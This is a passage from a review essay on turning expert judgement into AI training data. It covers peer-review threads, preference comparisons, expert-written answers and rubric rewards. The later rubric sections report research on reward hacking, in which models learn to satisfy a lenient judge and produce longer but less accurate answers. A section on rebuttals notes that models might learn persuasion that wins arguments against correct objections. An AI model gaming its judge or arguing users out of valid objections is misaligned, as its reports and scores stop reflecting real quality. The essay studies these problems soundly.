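Training on rebuttals raised actionability by 0.18 points but hardly changed helpfulness. It is impressive that such a small model came close to GPT-5-chat, though the annotators found GPT-5-chat's comments more helpful. When GPT-5-chat was the judge on 105 papers, it rated RbtAct's comment more actionable than its own 57% of the time, a lead that could be due to chance.

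Authors' reactions are also an imperfect guide to a comment's value. Authors may revise a paper after a trivial request but defend it against a deep objection, because adding a citation is easier than abandoning a false assumption. Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing only comments on the same aspect of a paper, and they report that minor issues don't account for all of the gain. They also acknowledge that authors sometimes make strategic promises in rebuttals.

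Zhang and colleagues tested whether training on Re² helps models predict decisions. Before training, a Llama model and a Qwen model predicted that all 1,000 test papers would be accepted, which supports Sun and colleagues' point that general-purpose models are too agreeable. Both models were 60.2% accurate, because the conferences had accepted that share of the papers. Training raised their accuracy only slightly, to 63.2% and 62.0%. Predictions of reviewers' scores improved more, with the Llama model's average error falling from 1.96 points to 1.14. A model could achieve much of that improvement just by learning which scores reviewers usually give.

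A model judge also rated the trained Llama model's replies in rebuttal discussions more highly, with the quality score rising from 6.94 to 7.35. But the judge was the same Llama model before training, and Li and colleagues' work on preference leakage gives reason to distrust a judge so closely related to the model it rates.

Accuracy scores for predicting acceptance decisions are hard to compare across tests. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, reports an accuracy of 74.2% for CycleReviewer, a model trained on about 5,000 papers and their reviews. An 8-billion-parameter version of CycleReviewer scored 54.2% on the Re² test. The tests used different papers, and accuracy depends heavily on the share of papers accepted. If a conference rejects 70% of submissions, a model that rejects everything is right 70% of the time.

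Models that were not specifically trained on reviews also struggle to score papers. *ReviewArena* gave six open-weight models each conference's instructions. The models used too narrow a range of scores and barely distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones. Models that wrote better reviews did not reliably give more accurate scores.

### Does training on reviews help with anything else?

Sun and colleagues address the objection that reviewing is too narrow a task to improve a general assistant. They argue that research is a demanding form of human reasoning, so a model that learns from it should acquire habits of thought that are useful elsewhere. They cite products like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web in many steps and writes a report. Such products show that research methods are useful for general questions, but they don't show that reviews are a good way to teach those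 methods.

In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of transfer. They split the reviews of 989 ICLR papers into separate points and added points written by GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each point was sound (rested on correct premises) and substantive (cast real doubt on a main claim). They trained small Qwen models to imitate the good points, then improved the models through reinforcement learning.

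The reward combines precision, the share of the model's points that are good, with recall, the share of the known good points that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a model makes five points and three are good, its precision is 0.6. If those three match three of the six known points, its recall is 0.5 and its reward is 0.55. A model that makes one safe criticism has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.17, so its reward falls to 0.29. Listing every conceivable fault also earns a low reward, because precision drops sharply.

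The reinforcement learning used only ICLR papers, but it also made the model better at reviewing computer code, legal contracts, stories and papers from Nature journals. This is real transfer, since a contract has little in common with a machine-learning paper. But all four tasks involve finding faults in a document, which is much narrower than general reasoning or alignment. GPT-5.4 both labelled the training data and graded the main results, though Ryu and colleagues report that the method still worked with a different grader.

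It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from experts. Models wrote 38% of the points in the dataset, and GPT-5.4 decided which ones were good. Ryu and colleagues argue against simply imitating human reviews, because reviewers mix questions of soundness with matters of taste. They also consider authors' replies too noisy to use as labels, whereas Wu and colleagues built their whole method on those replies.

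Other tests stay closer to the training data. *RebuttalAgent* (2026) trains a model to answer reviewers, but the test it calls "out-of-domain" consists of newer reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) questions whether earlier models trained on a few years of reviews generalise even to other conferences and research fields.

*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona, 2025) studied transfer in the opposite direction, from general reasoning to scientific argument. In one task, models read a sentence from a rebuttal and decided whether the author agreed with the reviewer, disputed the point or did neither. OpenAI's o3, a leading reasoning model at the time, was right 49.5% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model did better after training on scientific arguments that included peer reviews. Strong general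 reasoning didn't guarantee this skill, and a small amount of specialised data helped. Newer reasoning models might do better without such data.

None of these studies trained a model on review threads and then tested it on everyday advice, ethical arguments or honesty, and no other published study seems to have done so. This gap is serious because the proposal to use OpenReview for alignment and general reasoning depends on that kind of transfer. Researchers could test for transfer by training one copy of a model on complete threads and another on the same threads without the rebuttals and changed scores. They could then give both copies good and bad objections to their answers on unrelated subjects. If the copy trained on complete threads was better at changing its answers only in response to good objections, it would have learned something from the record of deliberation that the other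 copy did not learn from the reviews alone.

### When reviewers disagree

Another objection is that reviewers disagree too much for their judgements to be useful. NeurIPS has measured this disagreement twice by sending some submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%, and in 2021 they disagreed on 23% of 882. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5%. The 2021 rate is clearly better than chance, but with the same acceptance rate it still means that one committee would reject 46% of the papers the other accepted.

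Sun and colleagues reply that models should learn from the disagreement rather than from a single right answer. This makes sense when reviewers have different standards. One may think that a small improvement justifies a paper while another wants a new idea. Their written reviews can help a model distinguish these positions, which scores alone could not do. But if a reviewer has misread the main table, the model should learn that the reviewer is wrong. GPT-5.4 judged 45% of the points in Ryu and colleagues' dataset to be unsound or uncertain, though that figure includes points written by GPT-5.2. Human experts agreed only moderately on which points were good (a correlation of about 0.6), so there is no perfect standard for separating mistakes from legitimate differences.

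The final decision may not resolve the disagreement through argument either. Yang and colleagues measured how uncertain the decision on a paper remained once its average score was known. This uncertainty usually grew with the number of submissions, but in 2025 it fell well below the trend, even though ICLR received a record 11,672 papers. Area chairs may have coped with the workload by relying more on average scores, which would give the reasons in the reviews and rebuttals less influence. Yang and colleagues caution that more consistent reviewing could also explain the drop.

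### Are reviews getting worse?

Sun and colleagues themselves worry that conferences are growing faster than the supply of experienced reviewers, and that newcomers will copy bad habits. They illustrate this with the Wright-Fisher model, which biologists use to study how a gene spreads through a population. Here, bad reviews take the place of the gene. If one round has $G_t$ good reviews and $B_t$ bad ones, the number of bad reviews among the $N_{t+1}$ in the next round is

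$$B_{t+1} \sim \mathrm{Binomial}\left(N_{t+1},\; \frac{B_t}{(1+s)\,G_t + B_t}\right)$$

The fraction is the chance that a new review is bad. When $s$ is zero, reviewers copy the existing mix. They favour good examples when $s$ is positive and bad ones when it is negative.

Suppose 20% of reviews are bad and $s$ is −0.1. Leaving chance aside, the share rises to 30% after five rounds and 42% after ten. If the conference then trains its reviewers well enough to raise $s$ to 0.1, the share takes about 11 rounds to return to 20%. If it had done so after five rounds, the return would have taken about 6. Sun and colleagues' simulations also support acting early. Their approximation for large numbers of reviews appears to contain a sign error, because in it a positive $s$ makes bad reviews more common.

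The model illustrates the worry but does not measure it. Sun and colleagues chose the values of $s$ and the growth curve themselves instead of estimating them from reviews, and they call the model extremely simplified. Nobody counted the bad reviews at ICLR in any year. If $s$ is positive, the same formula predicts that reviews will improve without any intervention. Chance also has little effect at the conference's current size. With 35,000 reviews (about three per submission in 2025), it would typically move a 20% share by only 0.2 percentage points per round.

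The evidence about workloads is also weaker than it looks. Sun and colleagues estimate that ICLR had fewer than 1,000 reviewers in 2017 and more than 18,300 in 2025, while submissions rose from fewer than 500 to over 11,600. But they calculated the number of reviewers by assuming an average of three reviews each, so the estimate can't show whether the average reviewer's workload has changed.

To measure a decline, researchers would need to rate reviews from different years by the same standard. For *RottenReviews*, Ebrahimi, Sadeghian and colleagues had experts rate more than 700 reviews, each alongside its paper, on 13 qualities such as fairness and comprehensiveness. Their ICLR and NeurIPS reviews all come from 2024, so they can't show a trend at those conferences. Extending the ratings to other years would be expensive, and language models were poor substitutes for the experts. Even after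 fine-tuning, they predicted the experts' ratings less well than a simple statistical model that used features such as a review's length and politeness. Ryu and colleagues had more success with GPT-5.4, which agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but the researchers asked it about individual points instead of whole reviews.

### Reviews written by AI

Sun and colleagues reject replacing human reviewers with models because they see peer review as a way for researchers to shape their shared standards. Their objection doesn't cover reviewers who let a model write the review without disclosing it. In November 2025, Pangram Labs, which makes an AI-text detector, estimated that AI had written the full text of about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026.

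Detectors make mistakes, and Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that text a model wrote is hard to distinguish from text it only polished. This matters because ICLR allows reviewers to use AI for writing if they disclose it. A reviewer who reads the paper carefully and asks a model to improve the English has still supplied an expert judgement. But even if Pangram wrongly flagged a few percent of human reviews, that would not explain the 21% figure.

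AI-written reviews weaken one of the main arguments for OpenReview, that it keeps growing while other datasets stay fixed. Its newest reviews cover the newest research but are also the most likely to come from a model. A researcher who wants human judgements could use only reviews from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but those would be static data. Conference rules also differ, and CVPR, a computer-vision conference, bans language models from reviewing altogether, so its reviews may contain less AI text if reviewers obey.

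Training on AI-written reviews could also worsen the problem with each generation of models. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) studies this process and calls the result "scientific-judgment collapse". The paper also presents a reviewer model trained on a filtered set of official ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2025, with the caveat that the model is not evidence that filtering alone prevents the collapse.

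### Reviewers and authors with something to gain

Reviewers often have papers of their own at the same conference, so they have a stake in the outcome that a crowd worker comparing chatbot answers usually lacks. Wang and colleagues describe how this can distort reviewers' judgements. Some may give competing papers low scores or favour their collaborators. Groups of authors can also arrange to review one another's papers by requesting them when the conference asks for reviewers' preferences. Other reviewers write a few superficial lines because the conference requires them to review, or pass the work on to a student.

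Reviews biased by self-interest can look like ordinary expert disagreement. If a reviewer calls a rival's method unoriginal, a model can't detect from the thread that the reviewer has a competing paper, and anonymity hides this from the researchers who clean the data too. As with crowd workers' mistakes, averaging would reduce the effect of individual grudges but not of a habit many reviewers share, such as scoring harshly to improve their own papers' chances.

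Authors have an even clearer interest in the outcome, because they write rebuttals to get their papers accepted. *RebuttalAgent* uses the term "strategic persuasion" for this in its title and reports high scores for persuasiveness. A model trained on successful rebuttals might learn to correct misunderstandings, or it might learn to promise revisions and politely change the subject. The difference matters for alignment because an assistant that has learned to win arguments could talk users out of correct objections. Training only on replies that contain a checkable correction or a new result would reduce this risk, though someone would still have to check them.

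### Consent and exposed identities

Sun and colleagues call for privacy protection and careful anonymisation but do not discuss how to obtain reviewers' consent. In *Donation-based Peer Review Data Collection at ARR* (2023), Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych argue that older review data from conferences such as ICLR lacks explicit consent from reviewers and clear licences. They believe this rules out using the data for research, both legally and ethically, although researchers commonly do so. Yang and colleagues, however, treat OpenReview's public interface as permission to collect the data under the site's terms.

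Dycke and colleagues describe an alternative at ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for computational linguistics conferences. Reviewers choose whether to donate their reviews, and the authors must also agree. The dataset includes only accepted papers, to avoid leaking unpublished ideas, so it lacks the reviews of rejected papers, where the strongest objections are likely to be. Reviewers who donate may also write different reviews from those who refuse.

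Many researchers might let companies train models on their reviews if conferences asked them. Yang and colleagues surveyed 1,860 authors at four conferences that keep their reviews private, and 59.9% consented to the release of the anonymised scores their papers had received. But releasing those scores is a smaller commitment than allowing a company to train on reviews they wrote. The results also cover only authors who chose to respond.

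Anonymity can also fail, as it did in November 2025, when a fault at OpenReview exposed the identities of reviewers for ICLR 2026. Yang and colleagues excluded the 2026 scores from their main analysis because of the leak. Reviewers who fear that an angry author could learn their names may soften their criticism, which would make later threads a poorer record of what experts think. Those who regret taking part can do little, because, as Dycke and colleagues explain, nobody can remove a review from the copies and new datasets that others have already made.

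## How else can expert judgement be turned into training data?

Peer reviewers write to decide whether a conference should accept a paper, so researchers who train on reviews can only use what the reviewers happened to write. A developer who pays experts can choose the task. The experts might compare a model's answers, write better ones, list what a good answer should contain, or debate each other before they judge.

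### Specialists who compare answers

Comparing answers is the easiest of these tasks to organise on a large scale. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and 17 language models popular in August 2024 wrote the responses. Three to five annotators judged each pair separately, on a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use language models.

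Not all of these annotators were specialists. The general questions, which make up 46% of the dataset, required no particular qualification. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science questions, work experience as a software engineer for the programming questions, and fluency in the language for the multilingual ones.

Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones. They calculated it after removing much of the disagreement, so it doesn't show the very close agreement between annotators that such a score normally would. They dropped every pair for which any annotator had called both responses invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept only the three judgements that agreed most, and they dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart.

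Random scores would also look consistent after this treatment. Suppose three annotators each roll a die to choose one of the six scores, which run from −3 to 3 without a zero. Their kappa is zero, but the two-point rule keeps 28% of the pairs, and the kappa for those is 0.83. With five annotators, at least three scores must have the same sign, and scores with the same sign are never more than two points apart. The rule would never remove a pair, and kappa would be higher still.

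NVIDIA's annotators were clearly not choosing at random, because reward models learned useful things from their choices. But the 0.89 figure can't show that specialists agree with each other. It is also almost the same for science (0.894), programming (0.897) and general questions (0.896).

To test the data, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on different parts of it, starting each time from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. RM-Bench and JudgeBench both measure how often a reward model picks the better of two responses:

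| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| General questions only | 77.1 | 69.7 |
| Science only | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| Programming only | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| Multilingual only | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| General, science and programming | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| All four parts | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA's earlier dataset | 77.3 | 68.6 |

The best scores are about ten points higher than the top scores that the makers of the two tests had reported for earlier reward models (70.1 and 64.3). It is unclear how much of this gain came from expertise. The conversations are newer than those in HelpSteer2-Preference and nearly four times as long, and newer models wrote the responses. The experiments only swap one part of the dataset for another, which changes both the subject and the annotators. To isolate the effect of expertise, NVIDIA would have had to give the same pairs to specialists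 and general annotators, with the same checks for both.

The science comparisons come closest to showing a benefit. They did about as well as the general ones with roughly a quarter as many pairs (4,918 compared with 18,638), though the science questions themselves may be more useful for training a reward model.

The programming comparisons show how specialists can judge answers by different criteria from those used in a test. The reward model trained on them alone got 54.8% of JudgeBench's programming questions right, while the one trained on general questions got 59.5%. The difference is only two questions, but one would expect software engineers' judgements to improve the score. Wang and colleagues suggest that their instructions are responsible. They told the engineers to consider whether code was well commented and followed an established style, whereas JudgeBench scores code only on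 whether it works.

The best RM-Bench score came from fluency in a language rather than knowledge of a subject. The reward model trained on multilingual data did better because length affected its choices less. When the wrong answer was as short as the right one, both it and the English reward model chose correctly about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, the English model's accuracy fell to 60% and the multilingual model's to 78%. Yet the English reward model was much better for training a language model. It raised the Llama model's ArenaHard score from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual one raised it to 69.8.

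### Experts who write the answers

Someone comparing two answers can only pick one of them, and both may be poor. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, had experts supply the answers instead. They wanted a model to answer in keeping with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Under their framework, an answer needs more than quotations from religious sources. It should, for example, distinguish a position most scholars share from a minority view, and make clear when the tradition leaves a choice to the individual.

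Seven scholars worked on the data for about a year. They put questions to three language models at a time and rated each answer as great, acceptable or unacceptable. If at least one answer was unacceptable, they wrote a better one, edited a model's answer or approved one as it stood. This produced 2,782 answers, about a fifth of them copied word for word from a model. The scholars' ratings also produced 5,386 preference pairs, in which an approved answer is preferred to an unacceptable one.

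The researchers then trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. The baseline used nearly three million ordinary examples, another version added the experts' answers, and the last added both the answers and the preference pairs. The leaders of the three teams of scholars compared the results on 150 new questions without knowing which model had written what:

| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Tie | Both failed |
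|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and expert answers | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline and expert answers with pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| Expert answers without and with pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

A few thousand expert answers made a clear difference even when mixed with a thousand times as many other examples. Adding pairs of answers, with one marked as better, brought no statistically significant improvement. That may be because experts had written the better answer in 91% of the pairs, so the model had already been trained to imitate most of those answers.

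The improvement was largest on questions from the team that had written almost all of its own answers, where assessors preferred the new model 80% of the time. They preferred it only 33% of the time on questions from the team that had copied nearly half of its answers from models. This suggests that the experts' own writing mattered, although the baseline may also have been better at the second team's questions.

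The three assessors had helped define the framework and had written the test questions, so they were judging how well the model had learned their own standard. Length may also have influenced them. The new model's answers averaged 340 words and the baseline's 152, and the longer the new model's answer was relative to the baseline's, the more likely the assessors were to prefer it. Sencar and colleagues reply that the framework calls for context and explanation, which take more words, but they acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

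The assessors also disagreed often about individual questions. Their kappa was 0.142 across all the comparisons, with no judgements removed. That is low for three colleagues who had spent a year applying the same principles, though it isn't directly comparable with NVIDIA's figure because these four outcomes have no order. All three still preferred the new model overall.

### Experts who explain their reasons aloud

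Zou and Xu (2026) argue in *BC Protocol* that experts who write alone leave out reasoning steps that have become obvious to them. They propose recording a conversation in which a questioner who understands the field but is not an expert keeps asking questions until no doubtful step remains. Suppose an editor says that a detective story reveals its culprit too early. The questioner might ask whether she would still think so if the victim's sister had suspected the culprit from the start. To answer, the editor has to explain what "too early" depends on.

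Zou and Xu tested the method on decisions about fiction, with one of them as the expert and the other as the questioner. The expert first wrote out his reasoning on 20 topics alone, then talked through the same topics. Three language models scored both sets from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Written alone | Conversation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.63 | 2.91 | 0.256 |
| Stating hidden assumptions | 2.88 | 2.85 | 0.859 |
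| Naturalness of the reasoning | 1.30 | 4.80 | < 0.001 |
| Information for its length | 4.07 | 3.02 | < 0.001 |

If experts who write alone skip steps, the conversations should have scored higher for completeness and for stating assumptions. Neither difference was statistically significant. Zou and Xu suggest that the sample was too small and that a questioner with more training would do better. That is possible, but their claim remains unproven. The large gain in naturalness is also less meaningful than it seems, because the scoring instructions defined naturalness as signs of hesitation and self-correction, and a transcript of speech will nearly always have more of these than an essay.

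In *Creative Quality Alignment*, the same two researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 100 of these conversations. They tested it on 20 pairs of story choices, such as two ways for a scene to continue, and measured how strongly the model's probabilities favoured the better choice. The measure improved, with a p-value of 0.041, but they had tested seven versions of the model saved at different points in training and reported this one because of its result on the same 20 pairs. Five of the seven had p-values above the usual threshold of 0.05. If a method had no effect, seven independent tests would still produce at least one result below 0.05 about 30% of the time. Successive versions of one model are not independent, so the real risk is lower, but one result of 0.041 is weak evidence.

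The researchers did not test whether the trained model wrote better stories. They argue that this was unnecessary, because a language model uses the same probabilities to judge a text and to write one. By that reasoning, it is discouraging that training lowered the probability the model gave to real passages from published fiction, and lowered it slightly more than for news and popular science.

### From a rubric to a score

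An expert can also write a rubric, which a language model then applies to each new response. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests models in this way on 5,000 clinical conversations, with criteria written by physicians. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics for training as well. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that a response meets:

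$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $c_k$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues gave a weight of 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to avoiding a known pitfall.

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain. It usually isn't, because the combination can cause serious bleeding. Three answers might score as follows:

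| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests asking about paracetamol instead | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions heat or gentle movement | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids telling the user to stop taking warfarin | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
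| **Score** | 3.6 | **0.72** | **0.72** | **1.00** |

Answer A is two sentences long and gives the warning. Answer B says that ibuprofen is fine with food, then adds enough sensible advice to earn the same score as A. Answer C meets every criterion but also claims that taking the two drugs a few hours apart makes them safe. That claim is false and dangerous, but C still gets full marks because nobody thought to put the claim on the list.

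*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines the problem with answer B, that a response can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward on easier ones. One alternative is to group criteria so that a response earns their weight only if it meets all of them. If the warning and the advice to ask a doctor were grouped, A would still score 0.72 and B would fall to 0.53, but grouping would not fix the problem with answer C.

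### What rubrics achieved in training

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, the algorithm used for DeepSeek-R1. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses and GPT-4o-mini scored them. In their most successful version, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of adding up the weights.

For one comparison they trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions, for which they had the physicians' rubrics, and tested the models on 1,000 others:

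| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by physicians did no better than rubrics that a model derived from a good answer. Expertise still seems to have helped, because model-written rubrics did worse when the model had no such answer. So a physician might contribute as much by writing or approving one answer as by drafting a list of criteria.

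Imitating expert answers came last, although it worked well for Sencar and colleagues. The tests may explain the difference, since HealthBench scores responses against specific criteria, and training on rubrics is direct practice at meeting them. GPT-4o-mini also scored responses in both training and the main evaluation, so the trained models may have learned what this particular judge accepts. Better evidence for rubrics comes from a separate science experiment, where they raised scores on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, by up to 7% relative to training on a judge's ratings alone.

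In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) investigated how much a model can learn to satisfy its judge. They trained Qwen models on medical and scientific questions with rubrics from a public collection, and had three much stronger models check the judge's decisions. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met and measured the share that all three checkers rejected.

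In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger judge. The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often: accepting half of a two-part requirement, assuming something the response never stated, and accepting a related point in place of the right one. In the warfarin example, a judge making the third kind of mistake might count "ibuprofen can upset your stomach" as the warning about bleeding.

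On HealthBench, used as an outside check, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

However, a better judge does not fix a rubric with gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues also asked strong judges to compare the model before and after training. The judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but the untrained one when they didn't. Training had made the responses more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, much like answer C. Most of the gains were on criteria that a response meets by mentioning something. Longer responses meet more of these criteria, but they also contain more claims that could be wrong.

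Several groups are working on remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model doesn't train against a fixed list. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training based on the model's errors. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's defects before training begins. A human expert could do some of this work by periodically reading the highest-scoring responses and adding criteria for errors the list had missed, such as the false claim about spacing out the two drugs.

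Some judgements may not fit a list. In *Creative Quality Alignment*, the researchers describe their failed attempt to score fiction on six main qualities, each divided into narrower ones. Annotators could tell that a paragraph didn't work as a whole but couldn't trace the fault to any single item. The researchers argue that a story's qualities depend on each other, so a weighted sum misses how they combine. They report no figures for the failure. A judge who reads the list and then gives one overall rating, as in Gunjal and colleagues' best version, might avoid part of the problem.

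### Experts who discuss before they judge

Discussion comes closest to what Sun and colleagues mean by deliberation, and it is the part these projects used least. NVIDIA's annotators never saw each other's reasons. Zou and Xu's questioner drew out one expert's view without adding a second. Sencar and colleagues' scholars reviewed each other's work and left out a few questions they couldn't agree on enough. But the researchers didn't measure whether the reviews improved the answers, and leaving out those questions discarded the clearest cases of expert disagreement.

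More agreement after a discussion doesn't mean that the judgements are more accurate. Take the earlier example of five judges who are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. The effect of a discussion depends on who persuades whom:

| What happens | Agreement between two judges | Accuracy of the final label |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion, then a majority vote | 58% | 84% |
| Everyone adopts the majority's view | 100% | 84% |
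| Everyone follows the most confident judge, who is right 70% of the time | 100% | 70% |
| Any judge who is right can prove it to the others | 100% | Over 99% |

If everyone adopts the majority's view, each judge's accuracy rises from 70% to 84%, but a vote without discussion would have produced the same labels for less money. Following a confident speaker makes the labels worse. Discussion adds information beyond a vote only when a judge can demonstrate the right answer, which is more likely with a proof than with a story.

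The rating changes at ICLR could fit any of the last three rows, because nobody knows which ratings were right. A proper test would use questions with known answers. Experts would judge alone, discuss, and then judge again in private. A second group would judge twice without a discussion, since experts also change their minds on their own.

### What experts can't put into words

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) examines how often they do so, among other questions. The study covered nine experts who had scored business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. About three months later, some of the experts scored a set of proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. All the reported percentages are multiples of one eighth, so the set may have been very small.

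The researchers also asked the experts to describe their criteria and explain some example scores. They then edited the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to make it imitate each expert, and measured how often it gave exactly the same score as the expert. Adding an expert's stated criteria to a description of their background lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 points, and raised it for only one.

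This is a problem for rubrics, which consist of stated criteria. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't express, and that some of their explanations may be rationalisations, since they gave them after scoring the proposals. But editing parameters may also be a poor way to teach a model a set of rules. A larger model given the criteria alongside each proposal might have used them better.

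The model's accuracy also depended on which quality it was scoring. Across all the edits, it matched the experts' scores for technical validity 36% of the time but for innovativeness only 4% of the time. A reader can judge much of a proposal's technical validity from its text, while judging whether an idea is new takes knowledge of what already exists. Agreement also varied widely between experts. Before any training, the model gave the same score as one expert in 34% of cases and as another in only 2%. Averaging these experts' scores might produce a result that matches none of them.

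### Who counts as an expert

The choice of experts can determine the answer. Most people would accept a pharmacist's judgement on drug interactions. But about a tenth of the questions in Sencar and colleagues' dataset concern women's rights and gender, and a developer could put those to senior legal scholars, to scholars who read the same sources differently, or to women who live by the rules in question. Each choice gives a different group authority over the model's answers, and no test of expertise can show which group ought to have it. Sencar and colleagues say that their data represents one framework, not the opinions of Muslims in general, and that other experts might have judged some questions differently.

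A qualification can also be a poor guide to the skill a task needs. NVIDIA required software engineers to have work experience, which prepares them well to judge whether code is readable but doesn't guarantee that they will notice a hidden bug. Zou and Xu use one detective fiction reader's taste to represent expertise in fiction as a whole.

### What expert time costs

Expert data takes a lot of time to produce. Seven scholars needed a year to write 2,782 answers, or about eight each per week. NVIDIA's dataset contains at least 121,000 judgements, since NVIDIA kept three for each pair. If each took five minutes, that is about 10,000 hours of work, not counting the judgements that NVIDIA removed. Lambert's figure of \$500,000 for a typical contract would pay for this at about \$50 an hour, before the vendor's share.

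Written answers cost more. At the \$75 Chakrabarty and colleagues paid per excerpt, 2,782 answers would cost about \$209,000, while GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 cost about \$10,000.

Even so, large developers keep paying for expert data. NVIDIA hired its annotators through two companies, Scale AI and Translated. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still recruiting specialists in 2025, directly or through vendors, although they could have used their own models for the work. This hiring shows that the companies expected expert data to be worth its price, but it doesn't show which kind of data they were buying or how much it helped.

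The methods also differ in how much use a developer gets from an hour of expert work. A comparison covers two responses, which may soon be out of date. A rubric can score any number of new responses to the same question, including those of later models, until the models learn to exploit its gaps. Zou and Xu recorded 20 explanations in about three hours, which is little time if such explanations turn out to be useful. None of these projects spent the same amount on two methods and compared the resulting models, so a developer has little evidence for deciding how to divide a fixed budget between methods.
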